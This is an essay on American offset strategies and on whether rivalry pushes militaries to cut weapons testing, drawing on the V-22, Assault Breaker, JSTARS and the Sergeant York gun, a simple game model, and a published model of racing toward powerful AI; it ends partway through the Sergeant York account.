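# Offset strategies and racing incentives: Cold War precision weapons and military AI

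## What an offset strategy is, and how rivalry can shorten weapons testing

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for a rival's larger forces with better technology and new ways of using it. The term comes from American defence planning, and officials and historians now apply it to three periods. The United States relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and turned to precision strike from the 1970s, both times to counter the Soviet Union. From 2014 it tried to build a lead over China and Russia in artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines.

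A country that has given up on matching its rival's numbers needs better weapons that work and arrive in time. These needs can conflict because finding out whether a weapon works takes years. Offset framing presents a technology as the lead that must make up for a military disadvantage, and may therefore push a military to field the technology before testing it properly. There is evidence from the Cold War on whether this happens, and the question has arisen again as the United States and China compete in military AI.

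### The three American offsets

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence who led the most recent effort, gave the usual account of all three offset strategies in a January 2015 speech, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, he estimated that NATO would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. The United States could not afford that, and neither could Europe, which was still rebuilding after the war. Eisenhower chose to reduce manpower and rely on nuclear weapons, a policy his administration called the New Look. The United States had a large lead in these weapons, with 841 warheads to about 120 Soviet ones at the end of 1952, according to the journalist Peter Grier in *Air Force Magazine* in 2016. Defence spending fell from almost 14% of national output in 1953 to 9.7% in 1956.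 The policy document behind the New Look called nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and officials immediately disagreed about what that meant. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953) told Eisenhower that the State Department took the phrase as permission to plan, and that the president would still have to decide on use case by case. This First Offset weakened as the Soviet Union built up its own arsenal, and by the 1970s, in Work's view, the American threat was no longer credible.

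The Second Offset replaced nuclear weapons with accurate conventional ones. Soviet plans called for attacking in successive waves, or echelons, and NATO wanted to destroy the later waves far behind the front. A Pentagon research programme of 1973 recommended conventional weapons that would almost never miss. From 1977 Defence Secretary Harold Brown and his head of research, William Perry, turned the idea into programmes. Perry told Congress in 1978 that the goals were to see every valuable target on the battlefield, hit any target that could be seen and destroy any target that could be hit (Rebecca Grant, *The Second Offset*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2016). The programmes included stealth aircraft, battlefield radar, guided munitions and Assault Breaker, a trial system that linked radar to missiles for deep attack. Many of these programmes reached the forces only in the late 1980s and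 early 1990s (Tomes, *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, 2014).

Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset in November 2014. By then, China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defences that made it harder for the United States to send forces to Asia or Europe. Work preferred to respond with AI, machine learning and autonomous vehicles, which came mostly from commercial companies, unlike the nuclear and precision weapons of the earlier offsets. But *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) found that other leaders of the effort, and sometimes Work too, cared little which technologies it used.

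Gentile and colleagues caution that nobody in the 1950s spoke of a First Offset, and that advocates of the Third applied the numbering later, partly to persuade the Pentagon that the approach had worked before. It is hard to establish whether it had, because the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) never invaded Western Europe and so never tested either earlier offset.

### How a weapon gets tested

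The United States tests weapons in stages. In developmental testing, the manufacturer and the military office running the programme check the design against its specification and look for the limits of safe use. In operational testing, ordinary military users try the weapon in conditions close to combat. In a demonstration, by contrast, the developer chooses the conditions and aims to show that something can work. Live-fire testing checks whether a vehicle and its crew would survive being hit and whether a munition does the intended damage, according to HigherGov's *Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, a digest of Pentagon budget documents.

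Production overlaps with these stages. A programme normally begins with a small run, called low-rate initial production, and moves to full-rate production later. According to HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has completed its evaluation. But according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, the defence secretary may go ahead with full-rate production, and Congress may pay for it, even when DOT&E reports serious deficiencies, as happened with the F-35 fighter.

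A weakly tested system is one that a military puts to real use without independent testing in realistic conditions. The term describes how much a military knows about a weapon, not how well the weapon performs. Software with excellent laboratory scores is weakly tested if no independent office has tried it with ordinary users in the field. A gun that fails its operational test and goes to the troops anyway is not weakly tested, because its buyers knew it performed badly.

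Testing can also shrink while every stage formally remains in place. Managers can test under fewer flight conditions, obtain waivers, use a simulator instead of an aircraft, or leave the overseers short of staff. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered DOT&E to drop any function the law did not require and to cut its civilian workforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. Some DOT&E officers also feared that the armed services could use the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons, to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests.

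### The security dilemma and the belief in a race

Rivalry affects these choices through what scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe and cause it to respond. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviews the idea and applies it to AI. He takes up a puzzle raised by the political scientist Charles Glaser, which is why a state should mind that its rival feels less secure, since an insecure rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes when the rival arms in return, and both states end up having spent more for the same military balance or facing a worse kind of war. Germany, for example, developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side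 gained a significant advantage.

Scharre denies that military AI competition is an arms race in the usual sense. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which an arms race is abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, driven by the rivalry itself. Normal growth was 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. The estimate is six years old and covers a single year, so it doesn't measure growth. It still supports Scharre's point under Wallace's definition, because doubling AI spending in a year would have raised total spending by less than 1%. But Scharre's warning depends on whether officials felt that they were in a race, which the estimate can't show.

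Scharre warns that belief in a race can lead states to cut testing. He had already argued in Foreign Affairs' *Killer Apps* (2019) that the real danger for each country lay less in falling behind than in everyone rushing to deploy unsafe systems. His 2021 article explains how this could happen. Machine-learning systems fail in unfamiliar ways and the methods for testing them are immature, so full testing is slow and there is a strong temptation to shorten it. Militaries are also used to accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. An organisation that treats such losses as part of its work may accept somewhat more risk to get a weapon before a competitor does. This account is plausible, but Scharre gives no case of a military that skipped tests of an AI system because a rival was close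 behind. The closest parallels in the article are commercial, such as self-driving cars and airliners that companies hurried to market.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go further and argue that talk of an arms race with China already serves to justify lower safety standards for military AI. But they also report that American engineers developed the first formal analyses of acceptable risk, for nuclear systems, during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Intense rivalry can evidently coexist with demanding safety standards, at least where public institutions have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West consider that condition missing for AI.

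### Cut tests without a rival: the V-22

Scharre's most detailed military example is the V-22 Osprey, a Marine Corps aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. One danger was vortex ring state, in which a rotorcraft descending fast at low forward speed loses lift. This may cause a helicopter to land hard, but on a V-22 one rotor can lose lift before the other, making the aircraft roll over and dive.

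By Scharre's count, the programme flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of this hazard. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) reports that the 103 were conditions in a block of flight tests that included the investigation of vortex ring state. Managers cut them to 49 to recover cost and schedule, and crews flew 33 of those. The 16 they left out were at high weight and at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots. In April 2000 a V-22 entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19.

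The crash happened during the operational evaluation and exposed a danger that developmental testing should have explored. The Navy's own testers wrote that, because developmental testing of fast descents was incomplete, the pilots' manual did not give enough warning of the danger and the flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control, though no one can show that the missing flights would have saved the 19. The programme had also asked for 21 waivers before the evaluation began. Later that year the Pentagon's inspector general counted 22 deficiencies that the programme would not correct and test before the decision on full-rate production, due in December 2000. The defence secretary postponed that decision.

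No rival was racing to field a tiltrotor transport like the V-22. Scharre quotes the programme manager as saying that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. GAO described this incentive as common across the Pentagon. A failed test makes a programme look less attractive and makes budget cuts more likely, so managers have reason to postpone the hard tests and to say little about results. GAO had already warned in 1990 about the overlap of development and production in the V-22 programme. A racing incentive is a reason to field a weapon sooner, and accept more risk of failure, because a rival may field one first. The V-22 shows that budgets can have the same effect, so evidence that a military cut its tests does not, on its own, show that a racing incentive was the cause.

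### An illustration with two rivals

An invented example shows how a racing incentive would work if one were present. Two rivals are each developing the same kind of weapon. Each can test fully, which leaves a 2% chance of an accident, or field early, which leaves a 20% chance. An accident means a loss of 30 units, so the expected loss for each side is 0.6 units with full testing and 6 units with early fielding. If only one side fields early, it gains V from being first and the other side loses V. If both make the same choice, neither is first.

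| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: −0.6; B: −0.6 | A: −V − 0.6; B: V − 6 |
| **A fields early** | A: V − 6; B: −V − 0.6 | A: −6; B: −6 |

Suppose V is 4. If B tests, A gets −0.6 by testing and −2 by fielding early. If B fields early, A gets −4.6 by testing and −6 by fielding early. Testing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both test. Now suppose V is 10. If B tests, A gets −0.6 by testing and 4 by fielding early. If B fields early, A gets −10.6 by testing and −6 by fielding early. Fielding early is now better for each side whatever the other does, so both field early. Neither is first, and each gets −6 instead of the −0.6 it would have got if both had tested.

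The choice changes when V passes 5.4, which is the harm from an accident (30) multiplied by the extra chance of one (18 percentage points). Officials act on the value they perceive, so if they come to believe that being first is worth 10 when it is worth 4, they will field early even if the weapon has not changed. Underestimating the danger has the same effect. If they think early fielding carries a 10% risk instead of 20%, the threshold drops to 2.4 and even V = 4 is enough. Scharre thinks such mistakes are likely because organisations under pressure distort their own perception of risk. Sociologists have given the same explanation for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

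This simplified example assumes that the rivals choose once, cannot make agreements, and are harmed only by their own accidents. If one side's accident could also harm the other, for instance by starting a crisis, the threshold would stay at 5.4, because neither side's choice affects the other's accident rate, but the loss from both fielding early would be larger.

### A published model of the same problem

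In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a fuller model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. They say it also fits other technology races in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is "enmity", and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At e = 0 teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

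In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n equally cautious teams, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The reduction also adds ε/n to the probability that the team wins and causes a disaster. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the added risk, at s = μ/(en), or keep full safety if that exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when enmity is higher or there are more teams, and more when skill matters more relative to risk-taking (a larger μ).

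Counterintuitively, information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capability, one in three when each knows only its own, and five in twelve when both teams know both capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up the difference, and a leader takes risks when it sees a competitor close behind. Having no information is never more dangerous than having some, but private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

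More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the same settings give a risk of 60% without information and about 67% in each of the other cases. But extra teams lower the risk slightly when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

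Enmity, e, plays roughly the same role in this model as V does in the two-rival example, and telling a military that a rival's lead would be a catastrophe in effect sets e close to 1. However, a disaster in the model harms every team equally, which fits a world-changing AI better than a faulty missile. The result about information also needs to be applied carefully, because it concerns information about how capable each side is. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse rivals who can inspect each other's precautions and bargain over them, though they suggest that trust, shared projects and agreements could move the teams away from the dangerous outcome.

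### Three hypotheses about offset framing

Every military rivalry creates some pressure to shorten testing. Offset framing might add to that pressure in three ways. These are hypotheses that the historical cases can support or undermine.

The first is necessity. If a technology has to make up the difference between 92 divisions and 175, officials see delay as a gap in the country's defences and place more value on having the weapon soon. But failure also does more harm when the country depends on the weapon. In the two-rival example, doubling both V, from 4 to 8, and the loss from an accident, to 60, raises the threshold to 10.8, which is above V, so both sides keep testing. Necessity shortens testing only if officials worry more about delay than about failure.

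A second source of pressure is the claim that the lead will not last. Work said in 2015 that planners in the 1950s and in 1975 could choose an area of enduring advantage, but that this was no longer possible, so the Pentagon would have to keep updating its strategy. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, especially doubts that AI and autonomy are fields of lasting American advantage. If a lead lasts five years, a two-year test uses up much of it. If the hypothesis is right, the cases should show weaker pressure on testing in the Second Offset, whose architects thought the Soviet Union could not copy their weapons, than in the Third, other things being equal.

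The last hypothesis concerns deterrence, which depends on what the rival believes. Tomes (2015), in *Why the Cold War Offset Strategy was all about Deterrence and Stealth*, describes offset strategies as signals meant to make an adversary doubt its own plans. A successful demonstration can send such a signal long before an operational test, and a published failure can spoil it, so officials may come to prefer demonstrations and avoid operational tests. But a government that can deter its rival with a demonstration has less need to field the weapon quickly. Tomes also reports that the F-117 stealth aircraft, an offset programme, went ahead on an aggressive schedule outside the normal development and testing process, with first deliveries in 1982. That fits the necessity hypothesis better than the deterrence one, because the aircraft was secret and so could not send the Soviet Union a signal.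 Secrecy may also account for part of the unusual procedure.

The counterargument to all three is that militaries want reliable weapons and adopt new ones slowly. Commanders have to trust their equipment, and military specifications often demand more robustness than commercial ones, even if that makes the equipment bulkier or harder to use. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major American programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. On this view, the practical danger is that weapons arrive late, and rivalry helps by speeding up a slow bureaucracy.

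Scharre accepts most of this but replies that a programme can be slow overall and reckless in one part. The F-35 took 25 years to go from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, which the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer later called "acquisition malpractice". A long schedule therefore does not prove that testing was careful, and the dates of particular tests and decisions matter more than the length of a programme.

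The same three questions therefore apply to the Cold War and military AI cases. Was a planned test dropped, shortened or waived? Did the military field the system before testing was finished, rather than only buy early units or demonstrate it? Could something besides rivalry explain the decision, such as a budget deadline, a contractor's interest, an ongoing war, or a technology that nobody yet knew how to test? For the V-22, planned tests were cut, but the military did not field the aircraft before testing was finished, and money could explain the decision.

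## Assault Breaker: the precision-strike system the United States tested and did not field

Assault Breaker was the Second Offset's main trial of deep attack, and its managers planned from the start to move fast. From 1978 to 1982 the Pentagon tried to link an airborne radar, a missile and small self-guiding weapons so that NATO could destroy Soviet tanks about 100 kilometres behind the front. Auditors examined the test plan while the work was under way, and two detailed histories appeared later. These sources make it possible to distinguish the programme's haste from the decision about whether to field the system.

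### The tanks behind the front

The later waves of a Soviet attack were meant to advance through gaps that the first wave had opened in NATO's line. A NATO battalion might have faced as many as 120 tanks within thirty minutes, according to Tomes, and the next divisions would have been one to three days behind. GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) pointed out that the only way to hit those divisions without nuclear weapons was to fly aircraft over them. The 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours had made that look dangerous, because Egypt's Soviet-built air defences worked very well.

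NATO's other choice was to use nuclear weapons early. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) explains why planners had stopped believing in this option. Soviet nuclear forces had grown so much that a small nuclear war in Europe was now more likely to become a large one. Even a small one would be fought on the territory of the allies who had to approve the use of nuclear weapons, and planners could hardly imagine them agreeing before the front broke.

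William Perry presented his alternative to Congress in February 1978, in *The FY 1979 Department of Defense Program for Research, Development, and Acquisition* (Perry, 1978). He first cited the CIA's estimate that Soviet defence spending had grown by at least 3% a year for a decade and exceeded American spending by about 40%. Soviet factories were producing tanks and aircraft several times as fast as American ones. The administration proposed to raise American defence spending by about 3% a year, but Perry admitted that this would only keep the gap from widening.

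The United States therefore had to compete where it was stronger, and Perry named its allies, its industry and above all its technology. In electronics, for example, the military bought more than half of all integrated circuits in 1965 but only 7% by 1978, so commercial customers were now paying for research that the Pentagon could use and the Soviet Union could not easily match. Since the country could not afford every promising weapon, Perry wanted to cut the marginal ones and concentrate on those that multiplied the strength of existing forces. He gave top priority to precision-guided weapons, which would let the United States deter war "without having to compete tank for tank, missile for missile".

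This argument can support either patience or haste. Perry called precision weapons an area of "fundamental long-term advantage", and a country with a long lead has time to test. But he also told Congress that Soviet research seemed designed to overcome that lead, and the tank shortage already existed.

### How the system was supposed to work

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, had concluded in 1976 that the parts of a deep-attack system existed or nearly did, but nobody had tried to combine them. Perry gave the job to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops high-risk technology outside the armed services. Congress doubted the management arrangements and held back the first year's money, so DARPA began with its own funds.

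The attack started with an aircraft flying behind NATO's lines and looking sideways into enemy territory with a radar called Pave Mover. The Air Force already had a radar that made detailed pictures of the ground but followed moving vehicles poorly, while the Army had a helicopter radar that followed vehicles but had less range and detail. Pave Mover switched rapidly between imaging the ground and tracking vehicles. It sent its data to a ground station, where computers processed them and a commander chose a target.

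The Army would then launch a missile, which steered itself by measuring its own motion. This guidance was accurate enough to hit a bridge, but a column of tanks driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in three minutes. The radar therefore had to follow both the tanks and the missile and send the missile a corrected position in flight. The missile only had to reach what the engineers called a "basket", the space from which the small weapons it carried, or submunitions, could find the tanks. The designers used the area that a submunition could search to work out how accurate the missile had to be.

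DARPA kept two companies competing on each main part of the system. Hughes and Norden built rival radars. Martin Marietta adapted the Patriot air-defence missile and Vought adapted the Lance, a nuclear missile. According to *Assault Breaker* (Parsch, 2003), both versions could carry 20 submunitions, Martin Marietta's to about 100 kilometres and Vought's to about 120.

Both submunitions attacked tanks from above, where the armour is thinnest. The General Dynamics submunition glided over the battlefield, scanned a strip of ground 500 to 1,000 metres wide and flew into any tank it recognised. AVCO's SKEET scanned a much smaller area as it fell and fired a metal slug at a tank from roughly 100 metres away. SKEET-type weapons were five to ten times cheaper, but the gliding type searched about 50 times as much ground and could pierce thicker armour.

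GAO counted 11 steps between the first radar sweep and the explosion, all of which had to succeed. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 57% of the time. At 90% a step, it would work less than a third of the time. Good results from separate parts were therefore weak evidence that the whole system would work, so it needed end-to-end trials.

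### A test plan built for speed

Normally the Pentagon first settles what a system should be and then builds and tests early versions of its parts. DARPA did both at once, which GAO said was meant to speed up fielding. The original schedule called for a decision in late 1981 on full-scale development, the stage when spending rises steeply and a programme becomes hard to stop. The Air Force planned to make its own decision about the radar in March 1982, although radar tests would run until the middle of the year.

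GAO reported in February 1981 that the plan contained less testing, analysis and planning than the services usually completed before such a decision. Suitable links to carry target data and orders between the radar, the commander and the missile did not yet exist, so the demonstration would simulate them. An Army study of May 1980 had described the test conditions as benign. Researchers working for the Army's missile command warned that the submunitions would not face realistic terrain, weather or enemy countermeasures.

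The radar's more basic problem was that it could not reliably tell a tank from a truck. Pentagon officials thought it might need this ability for the system to be worth its cost, and an Army and Air Force working group warned in June 1980 that its absence could jeopardise the whole concept. DARPA had not designed the ability into the test radar and did not plan to test for it.

GAO was concerned because so much money was at stake. The services' preliminary estimate for a minimum system, enough to cover the fronts of two American corps, was $5.3 billion, including about $4.2 billion for the Army's missile programme. The whole demonstration was to cost $130 million, or 2.5% of the system's estimated cost, so a longer trial would have been cheap compared with buying a system that failed.

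GAO recommended a review of the test plan, a proper comparison with rival anti-tank weapons and a single office to run the programme, but it did not ask the Pentagon to stop. By then officials were already discussing a delay of about two years in full-scale development, which would leave time for more tests. The expected fielding date had slipped by five years. The programme's phases overlapped because it was rushed, but officials said a shortage of funds was one reason they had not started, or even planned, some tests of the system's effectiveness.

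### What the tests found

Trials of the components began in 1979 and went fairly well at first. The rival radars found and tracked targets, and the infrared seekers, which detect engine heat, located tanks from towers and helicopters. But a second kind of seeker, which used very short radio waves called millimetre waves, failed in free-fall tests, and DARPA dropped it in late 1980. This was a real loss for a weapon meant for Central Europe, because millimetre waves pass through smoke and cloud much better than infrared does.

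Software for the radars and ground stations was also harder to write than DARPA had expected, and the work fell about a year behind. In 1981 the Pentagon told Congress it planned to fire six missiles of each type, the last two of each at moving targets. The radar would find the targets and guide the missiles to them. Parsch counts 14 flights in 1981 and 1982, relatively few of them free of problems, and reports that the system was never tested against several moving targets at once.

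*DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991) gives the fullest account of the last trials. Several tests in late 1982 failed. In the final one, five General Dynamics submunitions hit five tanks, one each. The tanks were stationary, and a ground radar replaced the airborne Pave Mover. The SKEETs hit nothing in these final tests. The trials lacked some features the managers had wanted, partly because money had run short. The companies involved paid for much of the testing themselves.

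Five hits in five attempts did not prove that the submunitions were reliable. Submunitions that hit only 55% of the time would still score five out of five in about one such test in twenty, and this test followed a run of failures. Van Atta, Cook and colleagues were also unsure how realistic the test had been, and mention submunitions dropped from aircraft instead of released from a missile. An Army general, Donald Keith, had told Congress that even after a successful demonstration, engineers would still have to make the seeker and warhead small enough to fit together inside a missile.

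Both histories nevertheless conclude that Assault Breaker proved its concept. DARPA commissioned them, so that verdict calls for some caution, while the failures they record are easier to trust. Tomes gives a more favorable account, in which a demonstration in late 1981 succeeded against tanks ninety miles away. That is about 145 kilometres, farther than the range Parsch gives for either missile, and the two DARPA histories date the final tests a year later. The safest reading is that the submunitions could find and hit parked tanks in good conditions, but nobody had shown that the full chain could stop a moving column.

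### Why no service bought it

Perry left the Pentagon with the Carter administration in 1981, before the final tests. Assault Breaker then depended on two services that had never much wanted it. The Army would have had to rely on an Air Force radar, which might be busy elsewhere when the Army needed it. One DARPA manager also remembered a senior Army general saying in 1978 that the Army did not like missiles. The Air Force would have had to find targets for Army missiles instead of attacking those targets with its own aircraft, and its weapons developers preferred cruise missiles to ballistic ones.

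The Army was also paying for the M1 tank and the Air Force for the F-15 and F-16 fighters, and a working deep-strike missile might have raised the question of how many they still needed. Several other weapons for attacking Soviet reinforcements were due at about the same time, including a $3 billion family of Air Force anti-tank munitions. GAO thought that buying all of them in the planned numbers might cost too much.

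The test results gave the services a further reason for caution. Van Atta and colleagues observe that success against parked tanks might satisfy researchers but would be less persuasive to officers who had to fight with the system. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the institutional objections predated the tests and did not depend on them. In 1984 the Army and Air Force chiefs divided the concept between their services. The Army would build a ballistic missile, the Air Force a cruise missile, and they would share one radar aircraft. That same year NATO adopted follow-on forces attack, its plan to strike Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. Soviet commanders were already treating the American technology as a serious threat.

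Assault Breaker's components had mixed results. DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, a page on the agency's history, lists several descendants "ultimately fielded with high success". The Army Tactical Missile System did enter service in 1990, but it carried bomblets for use against soft targets such as supply sites and missile batteries. DARPA's list also includes BAT, a submunition meant to let the missile destroy tanks. The Army received a limited number from 2002 and cancelled the missile that carried them in 2003. The SKEET did better than BAT, becoming the basis of the Air Force's Sensor Fuzed Weapon even though it had missed every tank in the final tests of 1982. The most important technology was the radar, which became the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System (JSTARS).

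### An unfinished radar goes to war

The Air Force gave Grumman the contract to develop JSTARS in 1985. The aircraft, a converted Boeing 707 known as the E-8, made its first full test flight with the radar in December 1988. The Air Force did not expect it to be ready for service until 1997. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, two development aircraft existed.

General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the Gulf, asked for JSTARS and then cancelled the request because the system was still in testing and he was not sure it was mature enough for war. The U.S. Army's *JSTARS plays critical role in Operation Desert Storm* reports that in a European trial in September 1990, a JSTARS crew easily found three convoys of 25 vehicles moving at night, and that after a briefing in December, Schwarzkopf asked for the system again, by 15 January. The trial was a demonstration with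 set targets, not an operational test, so by any strict standard JSTARS was weakly tested when it went to the Gulf.

The preparations were improvised. Grumman was a day away from closing its JSTARS operation for Christmas when the order came, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its technicians spent three weeks bringing the equipment on the two aircraft back to the same standard, flying one while they upgraded the other. The services had no pool of trained operators, so they quickly trained 30 people from the Army and 40 from the Air Force to work alongside Grumman employees. JSTARS reached Saudi Arabia only hours before the war began, according to the magazine's *Joint STARS Does Its Stuff* (1991).

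The two JSTARS aircraft flew 49 missions on 49 consecutive nights, totalling more than 500 hours in the air. During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, operators spotted about 80 Iraqi vehicles on their way to reinforce the attack, and American aircraft stopped them. This closely resembled what Assault Breaker's designers had planned for a Soviet second wave, except that aircraft made the attacks and no missile took corrections from the radar in flight. When Iraqi forces left Kuwait City, JSTARS showed commanders where the columns were. The Army also fired 32 of its new missiles during the war, at air-defence sites, supply depots, artillery positions and bridges.

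GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* (1993) records that both services rated the radar's performance as excellent and that Army officials called it the most valuable intelligence and targeting system of the war. The services had an interest in praising the programme, however, because they were about to ask Congress to fund it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) later found that many post-war claims for other advanced weapons, including the F-117 and laser-guided bombs, were overstated or impossible to verify. The radar's success at Khafji is more credible because the Iraqi reinforcements did not get through. But Iraq's open desert and weak air force made the radar's task much easier than it would have been in Germany.

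JSTARS still needed testing after its success in the Gulf War. Congress wanted to buy it faster after the war, but the Air Force resisted, saying that combat had exposed things that still needed work. The deployment had also taken the two aircraft away from their test programme. General Ronald Fogleman, quoted in Aviation Week's *Less Disruptive*, called the war "very disruptive" to testing and development.

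Something similar happened in 1995, when the Air Force sent JSTARS to support NATO's peacekeeping force in Bosnia and evaluated it there instead of running the operational test planned for that November. The aircraft broke down too often and could not reach its required altitude, and with a typical fuel load it needed about 11,000 feet of runway when NATO's standard was 8,000. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, could confirm its effectiveness only in operations short of war and judged it unsuitable as tested. The Pentagon approved full-rate production anyway, in September 1996.

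The Soviet Union had dissolved almost five years earlier, so fear that Moscow would field such a radar first cannot explain the decision. GAO's later *Tactical Intelligence* report suggests a different kind of pressure, as officials were lobbying that autumn for NATO to choose JSTARS as its common system, and holding back production would not have helped them.

### Other rushed weapons of the Second Offset

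DARPA planned fewer tests of Assault Breaker than usual, the trials against moving targets never took place, and the Pentagon did not field the system. Perry's argument probably explains the tight schedule, while lack of money and the services' resistance explain much of the rest. The Pentagon did use the JSTARS radar before it was finished, but it did so because of a war, and Iraq was not racing to build a similar radar. Schwarzkopf had cancelled his first request for JSTARS because he doubted that it was ready, but he later wanted it for a war that was about to start.

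Assault Breaker was not fielded largely because two institutions did not want it. Nothing in the record suggests that weak tests alone would have stopped a buyer that wanted it, so the failure to field it does not show that the offset argument was harmless.

The F-117 stealth aircraft shows how quickly a system could advance when the buyer was willing. It skipped the normal development process. Perry ordered it after two smaller prototypes had flown successfully, and the plan was to deliver the first operational aircraft within four years. Van Atta and colleagues connect this to the aim of gaining the largest possible technical lead, which is almost word for word the offset argument. Perry chaired the panel that supervised the work. The Air Force had agreed to help pay for the prototypes on condition that money for later aircraft did not come from programmes it cared about more, and it did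 not have to share control with the Army. Assault Breaker gave the services neither protection for their preferred programmes nor sole control.

The offset argument shortened the F-117's development, but the Air Force tested the aircraft extensively and worked out new tactics for it before it fought in 1991.

In the same period, the Air Force also rushed a much more ordinary programme, the ALQ-184, a jammer that protects aircraft by interfering with enemy radar. According to a 1990 GAO report, the Air Force began production before operational testing and continued after the test results came back unfavourable. None of the jammers delivered to combat units was ready for use, and the Air Force later grounded them for a time because of a defect it could not fix. The jammer was meant to counter Soviet radars, so rivalry may have played some part. But the Air Force bought it before knowing whether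 it worked even though it was routine protective equipment, not part of the technological lead that was supposed to make up for Soviet numbers.

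## The Sergeant York gun and the 1983 law on independent weapons testing

The M247 Sergeant York was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that the US Army began buying in 1982, three years before it tested the gun in realistic battle conditions. Also known as DIVAD (Division Air Defense), it had a crew of three and mounted twin 40-millimetre cannon on an M48 tank chassis. The Army wanted it to replace the Vulcan, an older and slower gun. According to Defense Media Network, the Army expected its computer to track up to 48 flying objects at once, identify the hostile ones and fire at them in order of priority, starting with the closest.

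### A plan to save time and money

The Army started the programme in February 1977 to fill a gap in its defences against helicopters and low-flying aircraft near the front. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes a plan to buy 614 guns for $4.04 billion and to have the first unit ready by October 1983, years sooner than usual.

Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics built competing prototypes from existing parts, which the Army hoped would limit technical risk. The Army mostly left them alone, apart from a two-day review each quarter. It set 12 firm requirements and let the companies trade away any of 43 others to reduce costs, so Ford left out night vision. The Army also put off much of the testing until after production had begun. The postponed tests covered cold weather, durability, and whether ordinary soldiers could operate and repair the gun.

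The contract Ford won in May 1981 gave the Army options to buy 50, 96 and 130 guns in successive years at fixed prices. The options fell due on calendar dates, whether or not the gun had passed any test. GAO credits the fixed prices with keeping costs stable, but they also put pressure on officials, who would lose a good price if they waited. When GAO urged caution, the Pentagon replied that keeping to the schedule would save money. The Army also had an unusually broad warranty, under which Ford had to correct design faults at its own expense. But it covered only the contract's specifications, measured in controlled tests, and didn't guarantee that the gun would work in battle.

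### What the tests found

The two prototypes that arrived in 1980 were so immature that the Army cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration. GAO had advised developing both further before choosing a winner. In February 1982, GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982) warned that nobody could yet judge the gun reliably and that important tests would come only after the production decision. The Army exercised its first option that May. It also abandoned a seven-month reliability test after three failed attempts to show that the prototype was ready. By January 1983, Ford and the Army's project manager were jointly directing some of the reliability tests, which GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) called a departure from normal procedure. The Army still exercised its second option, bringing its orders to 146 guns.

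The first production gun arrived in March 1984. The Pentagon's head of research then refused to let the Army buy a third batch without a realistic trial. A short trial that July was largely inconclusive because the conditions were artificial and the numbers too small. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger withheld further production money until the Army completed two larger tests.

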